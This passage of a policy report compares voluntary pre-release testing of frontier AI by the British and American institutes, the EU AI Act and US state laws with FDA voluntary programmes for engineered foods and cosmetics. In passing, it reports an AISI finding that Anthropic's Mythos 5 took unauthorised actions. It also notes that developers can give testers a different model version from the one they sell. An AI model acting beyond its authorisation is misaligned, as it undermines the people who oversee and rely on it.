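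Politics may slow enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of major consequences. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring a similar response. The Commission can fine a company without its consent, but it still has to decide whether the case is worth a trade dispute. British ministers have been weighing much the same risk in deciding whether to pass a law at all.

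So far the Commission has used its powers successfully to obtain documents, but it has not tried to use them to obtain models. A company's written account of its containment is useful, but the Commission, unlike AISI after its July tests, has no test data of its own to check the account against.

### Three state laws built on disclosure

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. His veto message also mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. This is weak evidence for the replacement view, because the institute's work was a minor part of his argument and he signed a different frontier AI bill into law a year later.

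That law, SB 53, follows an approach called "trust but verify", which a group of experts had set out in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that later legislators can use.

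SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

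New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further in one respect by requiring outside audits, a requirement that the federal bill's drafters borrowed in June 2026.

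None of the three state laws appears to give a government access to a model before release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no state testing programme, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An Illinois auditor examines a company's practices rather than attacking an unreleased model on the government's behalf. Like President Biden's reporting rule, the state laws bind developers but fall below level 4.

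Legislators were selective about which voluntary practices they made compulsory:

| Voluntary practice | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a safety framework | Part of the code; the underlying duty to manage risk binds everyone | Compulsory, and public |
| Reporting serious incidents | Compulsory, though the threshold is unclear | Compulsory |
| Using outside evaluators | Part of the code | Disclosure in California; audits in Illinois |
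| Letting a government test a model | Only when the Commission requests it | Not required |

A published framework was the easiest requirement to adopt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written one before any state required it, so legislators had examples to look at and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. Voluntary practice did harden into law here, but the practice was companies publishing their own frameworks, and the change did not depend on testing by any institute.

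Government testing was harder for a state to copy. Requiring developers to hand over models is of little use without people to examine them, and California had no equivalent of AISI. Some of the tests also need classified knowledge about weapons, which states don't have. Legislators may have assumed that CAISI was already doing this work, though no sponsor seems to have given that as a reason. The American Enterprise Institute argues that the narrower approach of compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

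California now has the same staffing problem as the EU. Ziosi writes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of the report's contributors, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the institutes contributed

The institutes could hardly have influenced the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on the main terms in December 2023, a month after Britain founded AISI. When the Act became law the following summer, AISI had only recently carried out its pre-release testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute had no testing agreements.

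The later documents under the Act could have drawn on their work. The risks that the Commission lists for the most advanced models include chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, which are also AISI's main subjects. But developers' own safety frameworks covered much the same ground, so the overlap doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The July 2026 regulation is more suggestive, because its clauses on slow connections and on logs that reveal a tester's methods read as though someone with practical experience of testing had advised on them. That person could as easily have come from a university or a private evaluator.

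Christoph points to an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States. The network gives members a regular way to exchange methods and is developing shared approaches to evaluation. The AI Office could use it to learn from the institutes' tests without repeating their early mistakes, though membership alone doesn't show that the office has done so.

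Staffing offers little evidence that voluntary testing directly trained the EU's regulators. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, came from Oxford's computer science department, and most members of the Scientific Panel work in academia. A few former AISI testers on the office's safety team would be much better evidence, but the Commission's announcements don't mention any.

The companies' frameworks and California's expert report explain most of the content of the American state laws. CAISI may have an indirect role, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards, and CAISI's parent agency writes some of those. If CAISI published a standard way to test for hacking ability, developers in California would have to explain how they used it, even though CAISI has no power to require this itself.

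## Two older voluntary review programmes: genetically engineered foods and cosmetics in the United States

Governments have been testing AI models by consent for about three years, a short time in which to see whether a voluntary practice becomes law. Two programmes of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have much longer histories. Since the 1990s, developers of genetically engineered crops have shown the FDA their safety data before selling food from a new plant, and the law still doesn't require it. Cosmetics makers began registering voluntarily in 1972, and Congress made registration compulsory 50 years later. Nearly every crop developer took part and most cosmetics makers did not, but this difference only partly explains why only the cosmetics programme became compulsory.

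### How a food consultation works

The FDA published its policy on foods from new plant varieties in May 1992. Food companies already had a legal duty to sell safe food and had usually consulted the agency about new technologies, and the FDA expected them to consult it about engineered plants too. It completed the first review in May 1994, for Calgene's Flavr Savr tomato, which contained a gene that makes cells resistant to two antibiotics. The FDA's advisers then suggested a quicker route for foods that raised no serious scientific issues, which led to the consultation programme.

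*Regulatory Program of The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)* (Crawford, 2003), testimony from the agency's deputy commissioner, describes the steps in the voluntary review of genetically engineered foods. A company's scientists meet the FDA's while the plant is still in development, and the agency advises them on which tests to run. When the tests are complete, the company submits its findings on where the new genes came from and what they do, how much of any new protein the food contains, how its nutrients and natural toxins compare with those of ordinary varieties, and whether it might cause allergic reactions. FDA scientists can ask for more detail or further studies.

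Testing before sale can catch allergens that genetic engineering transfers from one food to another. According to the FDA's account in the Federal Register (2001), a company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve their protein for animal feed. The company's own tests found that people allergic to Brazil nuts were also allergic to the new beans, and it never sold the seed.

The FDA ends its review by sending the developer a letter, which is not an approval. According to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the agency uses the letter to say that it has no questions about the developer's assessment and to remind the developer that it remains legally responsible for the food's safety. The FDA relies on the developer's data, whereas AISI and CAISI run their own tests, so in this respect the AI institutes see more than the food regulator.

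### The rule that the FDA proposed and dropped

On 18 January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it and submit their data at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food. This would have been close to level 4 on the scale used here for AI testing. The FDA did not propose requiring its approval for every engineered food.

The FDA believed at the time that every developer with an engineered food on the American market had consulted it first, but it argued for a rule because of what might come later. The 45 completed consultations covered only nine general types of modification, mostly traits that helped farmers, such as resistance to insects or weedkiller. Developers were by then field-testing plants with changes to the food itself. About 45% of the country's plant-derived food came from abroad, and the FDA expected to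 know less about what foreign breeders were doing. Some members of the public also doubted that companies would keep consulting the agency voluntarily.

Groups that often disagree supported the proposal. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2001) called it a milestone for consumer confidence. The Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represents food retailers, backed it, as did Consumers Union (2001), which thought notice would matter more as other countries developed engineered foods. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, opposed it. It argued in its comments that the FDA was abandoning its principle of treating all new plant varieties equally, and that companies already had to worry about their reputations and lawsuits.

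By June 2003 the FDA had lost interest in the proposal. Crawford told a House subcommittee that it raised "policy and legal concerns" and was "not a pressing public health priority" because the voluntary process was working well. An Associated Press report, relayed in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *US Food and Drug Administration opts against further biotech review* (2003), described the agency as inclined to reject the rule.

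Here an official cited a successful voluntary programme as a reason not to create a duty. This supports the replacement view, and there is little evidence of this kind for AI. The official's statement doesn't show that the programme was the decisive reason. A new administration had also taken office, the FDA had legal doubts about the proposal, and the agency knew of no engineered food on the market that was less safe than the ordinary kind.

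An expensive accident didn't revive the rule either. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of a genetically engineered rice still under regulation had got into ordinary supplies, and several countries refused American rice. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), by Congress's audit office, GAO, cites no evidence that this or five other known releases harmed health. But representatives of the rice industry and grocery manufacturers wanted compulsory safety assessments, and the rice representative told the auditors that advance notice would have reduced the losses. FDA officials replied that the rule might no longer be needed.

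The FDA had dealt with the risk of such leaks by adding another voluntary scheme. Since June 2006, developers have been able to ask it to check a new protein while the plant is still in field trials. In 2024 it offered a lighter option for genome-edited plants, which scientists make by altering a plant's existing DNA. FDA's *Premarket Meetings for Food from Genome-Edited Plants* lists meetings about plants that don't warrant a full consultation.

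### How complete the food programme has been

The FDA had evaluated 50 foods through consultations by April 2002, according to GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), and 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program and Revises Guidance* (2019). These figures don't show what share of developers took part. The main evidence on that is the FDA's own statements. It "believed" in 2001 that everyone had consulted, Crawford was "not aware" of an exception in 2003, and the agency now says that developers "routinely participate". If a company had quietly sold an engineered food without a consultation, the FDA might not have known.

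The claim is still probably close to the truth, because developers could not avoid the government. At the 2003 hearing, published as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Review of Biotechnology in Agriculture* (2003), an Agriculture Department official called his department the "gatekeeper". A company had to notify the department or get a permit before a field trial, and afterwards had to petition it to lift its controls on the plant. Plants that made their own pesticide also needed clearance from the Environmental Protection Agency. A developer that had done all this would gain little by skipping the FDA. However, GAO found that the Agriculture Department had no formal way to alert the FDA to field trials that might deserve an early check.

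### Fifty years of voluntary cosmetics registration

The cosmetics industry designed much of its own voluntary programme. Its trade association petitioned the FDA in the autumn of 1971, and the agency began registering manufacturers in May 1972. The FDA later asked firms for ingredient lists and injury reports. *Lack of Authority Hampers Attempts To Increase Cosmetic Safety* (Staats, 1978), a report to Congress by the head of GAO, was the first thorough audit. The table shows the audit's figures beside the duties Congress eventually imposed.

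| What the FDA asked for | Firms that had supplied it by the end of 1977 | Duty under the 2022 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | 896 of about 2,200 manufacturers | Register each facility and renew every two years |
| Ingredients | 768 of 4,000 to 5,000 manufacturers, packers and distributors | List each product and its ingredients, with yearly updates |
| Injuries | 130 of 4,000 to 5,000 manufacturers, packers and distributors | Report serious adverse events |

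The share of firms taking part may understate how many products the programme covered. The trade association estimated that the FDA had ingredient data for about 80% of products, presumably because the biggest companies took part. The FDA thought the figure might be as low as 40% to 50%. Nobody could check either estimate because the total number of products on sale was unknown. The data also became outdated. One company reported 26 hair dyes in April 1973 and stopped making them that December, but the FDA only found out four years later.

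The FDA could go to court over a cosmetic it considered dangerous, but it had to prove the danger. After a shampoo concentrate injured a girl's eye, FDA scientists tested the product on rabbits' eyes and found it was an irritant. The government lost the case in January 1974 because it had not shown that the rabbit results applied to people, or that this shampoo was any worse than others on the market. An AI regulator that blocked a model because of one test score could face similar objections.

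Staats recommended in 1978 that Congress give the FDA more power over cosmetics, but little had changed a decade later. Ron Wyden, then a Democratic congressman from Oregon, requested a new audit after a 1988 hearing, according to Remapping Debate's *Chronic under-regulation*. The audit found that 778 of an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 companies had registered by July 1989, the Roanoke Times reported. Wyden complained that "anyone could make cosmetics in their bathtub" without telling the FDA.

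The agency and the trade association had tried to recruit more firms by cutting paperwork and promoting the scheme at industry meetings. The summary of GAO's *Cosmetics Regulation* (1990) reports that the number of registered companies rose from 94 to 778 in a year, but 896 had registered by 1977, so the figure of 94 may count something else. The share of distributors filing injury reports is a more useful measure, and it was about 3%, roughly the same as in 1977.

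### What the 2022 act changed

Congress passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act on 29 December 2022. Besides the duties in the table, companies must now keep records that support the safety of their products. The FDA can inspect records, order recalls and suspend a facility's registration, which stops the facility from selling cosmetics in the United States. The agency closed the voluntary system in March 2023 (FDA, 2023).

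The voluntary cosmetics programme had received 5,176 registrations and 35,102 product listings by the time the act passed, according to Kozlowski's *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*. FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products* shows that the compulsory programme had 16,398 facilities and 1,298,361 products by 30 June 2026, about three times as many facilities and 37 times as many products. Even these totals are incomplete, because the act exempts some small businesses. Companies' injury reports also more than tripled.

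This is decent evidence for the preparation view, because the act made all three parts of the 1972 programme mandatory. But any regulator would want to know who makes a product, what is in it and whom it has hurt, so Congress might have chosen the same duties without the programme. Like the state laws on AI, the act makes companies disclose more but does not make them wait for a government test or approval before sale.

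It is harder to establish why Congress acted in 2022 and not in 1978 or 1990. Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, credits a bipartisan effort of more than a decade and doesn't rank the pressures behind it. Injuries and contamination probably played a part, since the act requires the FDA to set standard tests for asbestos in talc and rules for labelling allergens in fragrances. Such harms build pressure on Congress slowly. GAO's *Cosmetic Safety* (2023) notes that the effects of suspect ingredients are hard to confirm, partly because they may take years to develop.

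State laws may also have mattered. The act overrides state rules on subjects such as registration, recalls and injury reporting, which gave manufacturers a reason to accept a federal law. The evidence that retailers pushed for the act is the weakest. In September 2026 the FDA told retailers and manufacturers that it doesn't issue certificates of registration, which suggests that shops may now be asking suppliers for proof. But this was after the act passed, so it doesn't show that retailers pushed for it.

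Campaigners cited low participation as a reason to legislate. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, told a hearing on one cosmetics bill that voluntary reporting was "woefully incomplete", according to its *Cosmetics Safety 'Virtually Unregulated' by Federal Law*. Staats and Wyden had made the same argument decades earlier but did not get a law.

### Does full participation prevent a law?

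Officials sometimes cited how well a voluntary programme was working when they argued for or against legal requirements. The FDA defended its inaction on engineered foods by pointing to a consultation process that worked, and Wyden cited missing cosmetics registrations to argue for mandatory requirements.

The timing fits much less well. The FDA proposed its food rule when it believed participation was complete, so full participation hadn't removed the pressure for a law. Most cosmetics makers stayed out of their voluntary programme for 50 years, and Congress passed a law only in the last of those years, so low participation can't by itself explain why the law passed when it did.

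The two programmes also differed in who could make them mandatory. The FDA thought it could require notice of engineered foods by regulation, under its existing powers, but requiring cosmetics makers to register took a new act of Congress. The food rule therefore needed less political effort, yet it failed even with the support of the main industry association. This suggests that industry support is not enough when the responsible agency sees no urgent problem.

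A better explanation may be that the FDA's existing powers affected both participation and the demand for a law. A company with a new engineered food had other agencies to satisfy, and some ingredients needed the FDA's approval before sale. Consulting was an easy way to avoid trouble, and the FDA had less need for a new rule because it could already act. A cosmetics maker faced fewer legal checks, so it had less reason to register, and the FDA had more reason to want new powers. If so, strong existing law produces high participation and also makes further legislation seem less urgent, but the participation itself doesn't prevent legislation. Two cases can't prove this, but it fits both of them better than participation alone.

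### Where AI testing differs

AI changes much faster than genetically engineered crops or cosmetics. In 2003 the FDA could still rely on a scientific judgement it had published in 1992. If the proposed 120 days' notice had applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, the company would have had to give notice in early May, a month before it released Mythos 5. A finding that voluntary testing is "working well" could go out of date within one or two releases.

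Frontier AI also has far fewer developers than cosmetics has manufacturers. In the 1970s the FDA discovered about 1,000 cosmetics manufacturers it had never inspected because it hadn't known they existed. Governments know who builds frontier models, so a register would add less in AI than it did in cosmetics. The difficulty in AI is getting access to the models and acting on test results. Having so few developers also makes participation rates less informative, because one refusal could leave the most dangerous model of the year untested.

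Governments want access to AI models partly for national security, a reason with no real equivalent in food or cosmetics. This could make a law more likely, because officials won't want to depend on a company's goodwill for a warning about hacking. It also encourages secrecy. The FDA publishes an inventory of its completed food consultations, whereas CAISI has reportedly had to stop publishing what it finds. Without published findings, legislators have little basis for judging whether voluntary testing works.

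The food programme differs from voluntary AI testing most in the law behind it. An engineered food that endangers health is illegal whether or not its developer consulted the FDA, and the agency can ask a court to seize it, stop its sale or punish those responsible. Consultation helps a company meet a duty it already has. The closest parallel in AI is the European Union, where officials hold informal talks with developers who already have legal duties. American developers who work with CAISI have no comparable federal safety duty, and the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic. The food programme is therefore weak evidence that voluntary AI testing could work indefinitely without a statute.

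## What turns consent into law, and what prevents it

Neither Britain nor the United States had turned its testing agreements into a legal duty by December 2026. Companies' safety frameworks and cosmetics registration did become compulsory, but both involve giving information to the authorities or the public, and neither lets officials test products before sale. The table uses the five-level scale for every case, though the scale fits food and cosmetics only loosely.

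| Arrangement | Level at the start | Level in December 2026 | What moved it or held it in place | Does a law reuse the voluntary terms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American testing agreements | 2 | 2 | A new administration renegotiated them, and Congress passed nothing | No law yet; one House bill would keep them voluntary |
| Executive order of June 2026 | 2 at most | 2 at most | Opposition cut the government's review from 90 days to 30 | No law |
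| Export controls on Anthropic | 5, if the 2018 statute applies | Lifted, with conditions | A reported weakness in safeguards, then Anthropic's promises | No; the statute is older than the agreements |
| British early access | 1 | 2 | Ministers signed memoranda but put off a bill | No law yet |
| EU AI Act | No earlier scheme | 4, and 5 for models on sale | Legislators acted before the institutes had done much testing | Partly; companies' frameworks are in the code, but the testing powers are new |
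| California, New York and Illinois | Companies' own frameworks | Binding, but below 4 | State legislators, with an expert report in California | Yes for frameworks, no for government testing |
| Engineered foods | 1 | 1 | The FDA dropped its proposed rule | No |
| Cosmetics | 1 | Binding, but below 4 | Probably injuries, campaigning and state laws | Yes, all three parts |

Of these governments, only the EU has a clear legal power to test a model against its developer's wishes, and it had no testing agreements of its own to build on.

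### If a developer refuses

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue finishes training a new model in December 2026, using more than 10^26 operations. The company sells older models in California, Britain and the EU, and has signed memoranda with both institutes. It plans to launch the new model in a month and refuses to let anyone outside the company see it first.

If a company refused to give CAISI a model, CAISI could ask again and tell the commerce secretary about the refusal. It could not sue, because the memorandum doesn't bind the company. The secretary could try to require an export licence, as he did with Anthropic in June. That might keep the model away from foreigners, but it would not give CAISI a copy.

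If a developer withheld a new model before launch, AISI could tell ministers, but neither AISI nor ministers could fine the company. AISI could also test the developer's older models as a customer, and test the new one the same way after launch. Even evidence of serious danger would not give it any more power. As Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't make it do so.

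The European Commission could send a formal request for information the same day, with a deadline and a warning about fines, which could reach 3% of turnover, or $300 million. The Commission probably could not demand the model itself that day, because its AI Office would first have to consult the member states' board and show that the company's documents were inadequate or that the model might pose a systemic risk. The company might also argue that an unreleased model is exempt as research, but that argument would fail once the model went on sale in the EU.

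California might already know something about the model, since large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But it could not demand access. When the company launched the model, it would have to publish the extent to which outside evaluators had been involved, but it could lawfully report that none had been. If the company's own safety framework promised outside testing, however, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, because California requires developers to follow their frameworks.

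None of the four would have the model by the end of the day. The Commission would have the best chance of getting it later, but perhaps not within the month before launch.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Economists have studied similar bargains over pollution, in which firms cut emissions voluntarily and the government holds off on legislating. If a firm sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it 100, its expected cost is 30, so it should accept voluntary cuts costing up to 30 if they remove the threat. Cuts costing 20 would leave it 10 better off on average. The government may also prefer the bargain, because it gets some protection for certain instead of a 30% chance of more.

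Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, formally model this kind of bargain. They find that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that the firm generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the best result for society, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

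In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that voluntary action by firms can also prevent a law because consumers find it expensive to organise and demand one. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 30, so they would campaign. If firms voluntarily provide 25 of that benefit, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. The paper also found that firms released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, rose.

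In both models, a successful agreement forestalls a law. The firm accepts the burden to avoid legislation, and would have no reason to do so if the legislation were coming anyway. Stanford GSB (2019) summarised a study of a similar motive, in which firms may go beyond the law to reduce support for regulation. In 2003, an FDA official told Congress that voluntary food consultations were working well, which is the kind of argument such firms would hope for.

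The simple calculation assumes that the agreement removes the threat completely. If it only cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 10%, the firm should accept a burden of no more than 20. If officials instead learn from the testing how to regulate, and the chance rises to 40%, the firm's expected cost goes up by 10. It would then agree only if the benefits of testing exceeded the burden by at least 10. David Sacks worried about roughly this second outcome in the May draft of the executive order.

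The prediction also fails when a firm wants its rivals to be bound. Suppose one developer already spends money on government testing each year and a competitor spends nothing. A law requiring the same tests of everyone would add almost nothing to the first developer's costs but would add the full cost of testing to its competitor's, so we would expect the first developer to support it. OpenAI's plan to make CAISI's tests compulsory, without giving CAISI the power to block releases, fits this pattern well.

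When several firms are involved, a company that refuses testing can also free-ride, because it still benefits if its competitors' cooperation prevents a law. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000), Dawson and Segerson use a related model and find that some firms will still take part even though others free-ride. That resembles Britain, where three large developers gave early access and xAI and Meta apparently did not. But their model has a fixed industry-wide target and an explicit threat of a tax, and AI testing has had neither.

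The threat of legislation can't be the whole explanation for the AI agreements. A federal law looked unlikely in 2025, after President Trump revoked the reporting rule, yet OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes deep access that year. State bills may have kept some pressure on the companies. They also got free expert help with their safeguards, which is useful whether or not legislators act. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* similarly lists lower costs as one possible reason companies voluntarily cut pollution.

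*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) offers another explanation for why voluntary schemes and weak law go together. A government may turn to a voluntary scheme because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. In that case, the scheme didn't prevent stronger law, and ending it would not lead to stronger law. This explanation fits Britain in 2025 better than the threat models do. Ministers delayed their bill mainly because of investment, copyright and the Trump administration, and there is no sign that developers' cooperation with AISI persuaded them to delay it.

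### Soft law as a first step

Scholars of international relations call rules that fall short of full legal force "soft law". *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise and legally binding, with an outside body that has authority to interpret and apply it. Rules can be softer in any of these respects. Soft law is sometimes a step towards hard law, but Abbott and Snidal emphasise that governments and firms often prefer it for its own sake, because it is easier to agree on and to change as people learn.

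By this standard the American memoranda are soft in every respect. They don't bind, the public announcement doesn't define a "major" model, and nobody outside the two parties can settle a dispute. The EU's code of practice is more precise because it sets 20 business days for evaluations, but companies can choose not to sign it. The EU's testing power was binding but vague until the regulation of July 2026 spelled out what access the Commission could ask for. So a voluntary scheme could become much more precise without moving up the five-level scale, and the added detail would still help whoever drafted a later law.

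Soft law can also obstruct hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat the two as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. The House Science Committee's bill would give CAISI a more secure base for developing tests, which would complement later regulation, but its limits on how regulators use developers' information could obstruct that regulation.

### Which causes fit the cases

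AISI's expertise has grown without bringing a law much closer. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 100 technical specialists by late 2026. In between, British ministers promised a bill and then put it off. Asked in a written question in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The EU, meanwhile, legislated with almost no testers. Expertise probably affects whether a law works more than whether it passes.

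Some people have even used AISI's expertise as a reason not to give it powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended giving AISI a basis in statute but no regulatory role, arguing that becoming a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. This would make level 3 the intended end point for AISI, though the paper allowed that a separate regulator might eventually be necessary.

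Norms seem to affect what goes into a law more than when it passes. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. The Tony Blair Institute called these promises a good starting point for legislation but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal requirements. Three American states have since required frameworks of roughly this kind. Early access has been harder to turn into law, partly because the practice varies so much. A legislator who wanted to require it would have to choose between the three working days AISI had with one Anthropic model and the months it spent on OpenAI's safeguards.

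Support from compliant firms that want equal rules has only sometimes led to a binding requirement. The biotechnology industry's main association supported compulsory notice for engineered foods in 2001, and the FDA still dropped the rule. Cosmetics makers had another reason to accept a federal law, since it would override some state rules. By the earlier calculation, an override reduces the law's net cost to a firm, so the firm resists the law less. The FRONTIER Act offers AI developers the same trade, but it hasn't passed, so the cosmetics law is the only example of the trade succeeding.

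Public incidents have had the quickest effect. Members of Congress cited the July 2026 break-ins within days. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and put their evidence to four developers the same day (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later that committee published its list of missing powers.

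But an incident doesn't always favour a law over a voluntary agreement. If it raises the chance of legislation from 30% to 50%, it also raises the burden a firm should volunteer from 30 to 50, and the government may accept the better offer. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic promised more early access and the Commerce Department lifted the controls it had imposed in June. The escape of engineered rice in 2006 led to no safety-review rule, probably because nobody could show that the rice had hurt anyone and the FDA saw no urgency.

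Consent becomes law much more easily when a bill is already moving. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added the rules for general-purpose models. British ministers put their AI clause into a cybersecurity bill for similar reasons. But the older bill limits the newer clause. On 30 November the British government promised to pass the bill, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed what it would cover, including essential services, data centres and IT providers, but not AI developers. In the same announcement, the government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the prime minister was still relying on consent for the testing itself.

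Jurisdiction best explains Britain's position against mandatory testing. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, including models that anyone can download. Metreweli compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a British law could cut Britain off from it.

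This is the clearest British statement that the need for access is a reason not to legislate. It also makes the modest reading of the October clause more likely, since a government that planned to use the clause to compel tests would hardly have ruled out compulsory testing seven weeks later.

Reynolds's argument is stronger against slow or unpredictable approval, because a company that had to wait months could launch elsewhere first. It is weaker against a duty to give AISI a model for a week or two, which the most cooperative developers have often done voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) proposed making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. Few companies would give up that market to avoid a short test. But companies might delay launching there, and an American ban on sharing the model would still defeat the law.

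Relying on goodwill carries a similar risk. In July 2026 researchers told MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced AI, and a Commons committee warned the next day that even allies might not provide it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The White House interrupted AISI's access two months later. Reynolds's statement may also weaken Britain's bargaining position, because companies that think a law is unlikely have less reason to volunteer anything that doesn't benefit them.

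### Does needing access make the testers softer?

If ministers avoid passing a law for fear of losing access, testers might avoid criticism for the same reason. They could choose gentler tests, report flaws vaguely or keep quiet. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or know it well, and many of the evaluators thought current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. This is only weak evidence about AISI, because it dates from 2024 and the complaint covered companies' own testing as well as the safety institutes'.

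The Ada Lovelace Institute also described a problem that can arise even when nobody is timid. A company can give testers one version of a model and sell a later version with different safety features. Testers who depend on the company's cooperation may not find out, and their favourable report would then describe a version that isn't on sale.

AISI's publications give some reassurance about its independence. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, by a fellow whose post carries Google's name, notes that AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's first Mythos model within a week, warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure. That evaluation did little to test AISI's independence, because the warning supported Anthropic's own reason for restricting the model. AISI's report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in July 2026 is better evidence, because it embarrassed Anthropic,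 and Anthropic still gave AISI Mythos 5.2 before release.

Findings that AISI doesn't publish are harder to check. CEPA states that, before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed all of the dozen or more weaknesses AISI had found. OpenAI claims less, saying that the work continued through the launch and led to several kinds of change. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without AISI's reports on the individual flaws, and there are good security reasons to keep some of those private. In the United States, the administration reportedly halted CAISI's publications, so the halt isn't evidence that developers silenced the testers.

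Staff move between government and AI companies in both directions. The Star reported that AISI's employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and CEPA says AISI's hiring from Google DeepMind and other laboratories helped build companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

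Such moves give people a motive to stay on good terms with the companies, but they don't show that anyone softened a test. An institute that refused to hire from these companies would know much less about their models. Clifford's case is the most troubling because his two roles overlap, though ARIA doesn't test models for AISI.

The institutes reply that they are more independent than the alternatives. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. This is right about money, since taxpayers fund AISI and a private evaluator may depend on a developer's fees. The argument is less convincing about access. The same passage describes evaluators as a "constructive partner" to developers, and a partner that can lose its access has an interest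 in keeping it.

Comparing what AISI says about open-weight and closed models could help show whether its dependence on developers for access softens its criticism. AISI can download open-weight models without anyone's permission, so it has less to lose by criticising them. If it described similar flaws more bluntly in open models than in closed ones, after allowing for what it must keep secret for security, dependence would be a likely cause.

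The stronger effect may be on the institutes' powers. If developers cooperate with AISI because it can't punish them, as the Tony Blair Institute's argument implies, then any request for new powers puts its existing access at risk. AISI has little reason to ask for such powers, though there is no public sign that it has lobbied against them.
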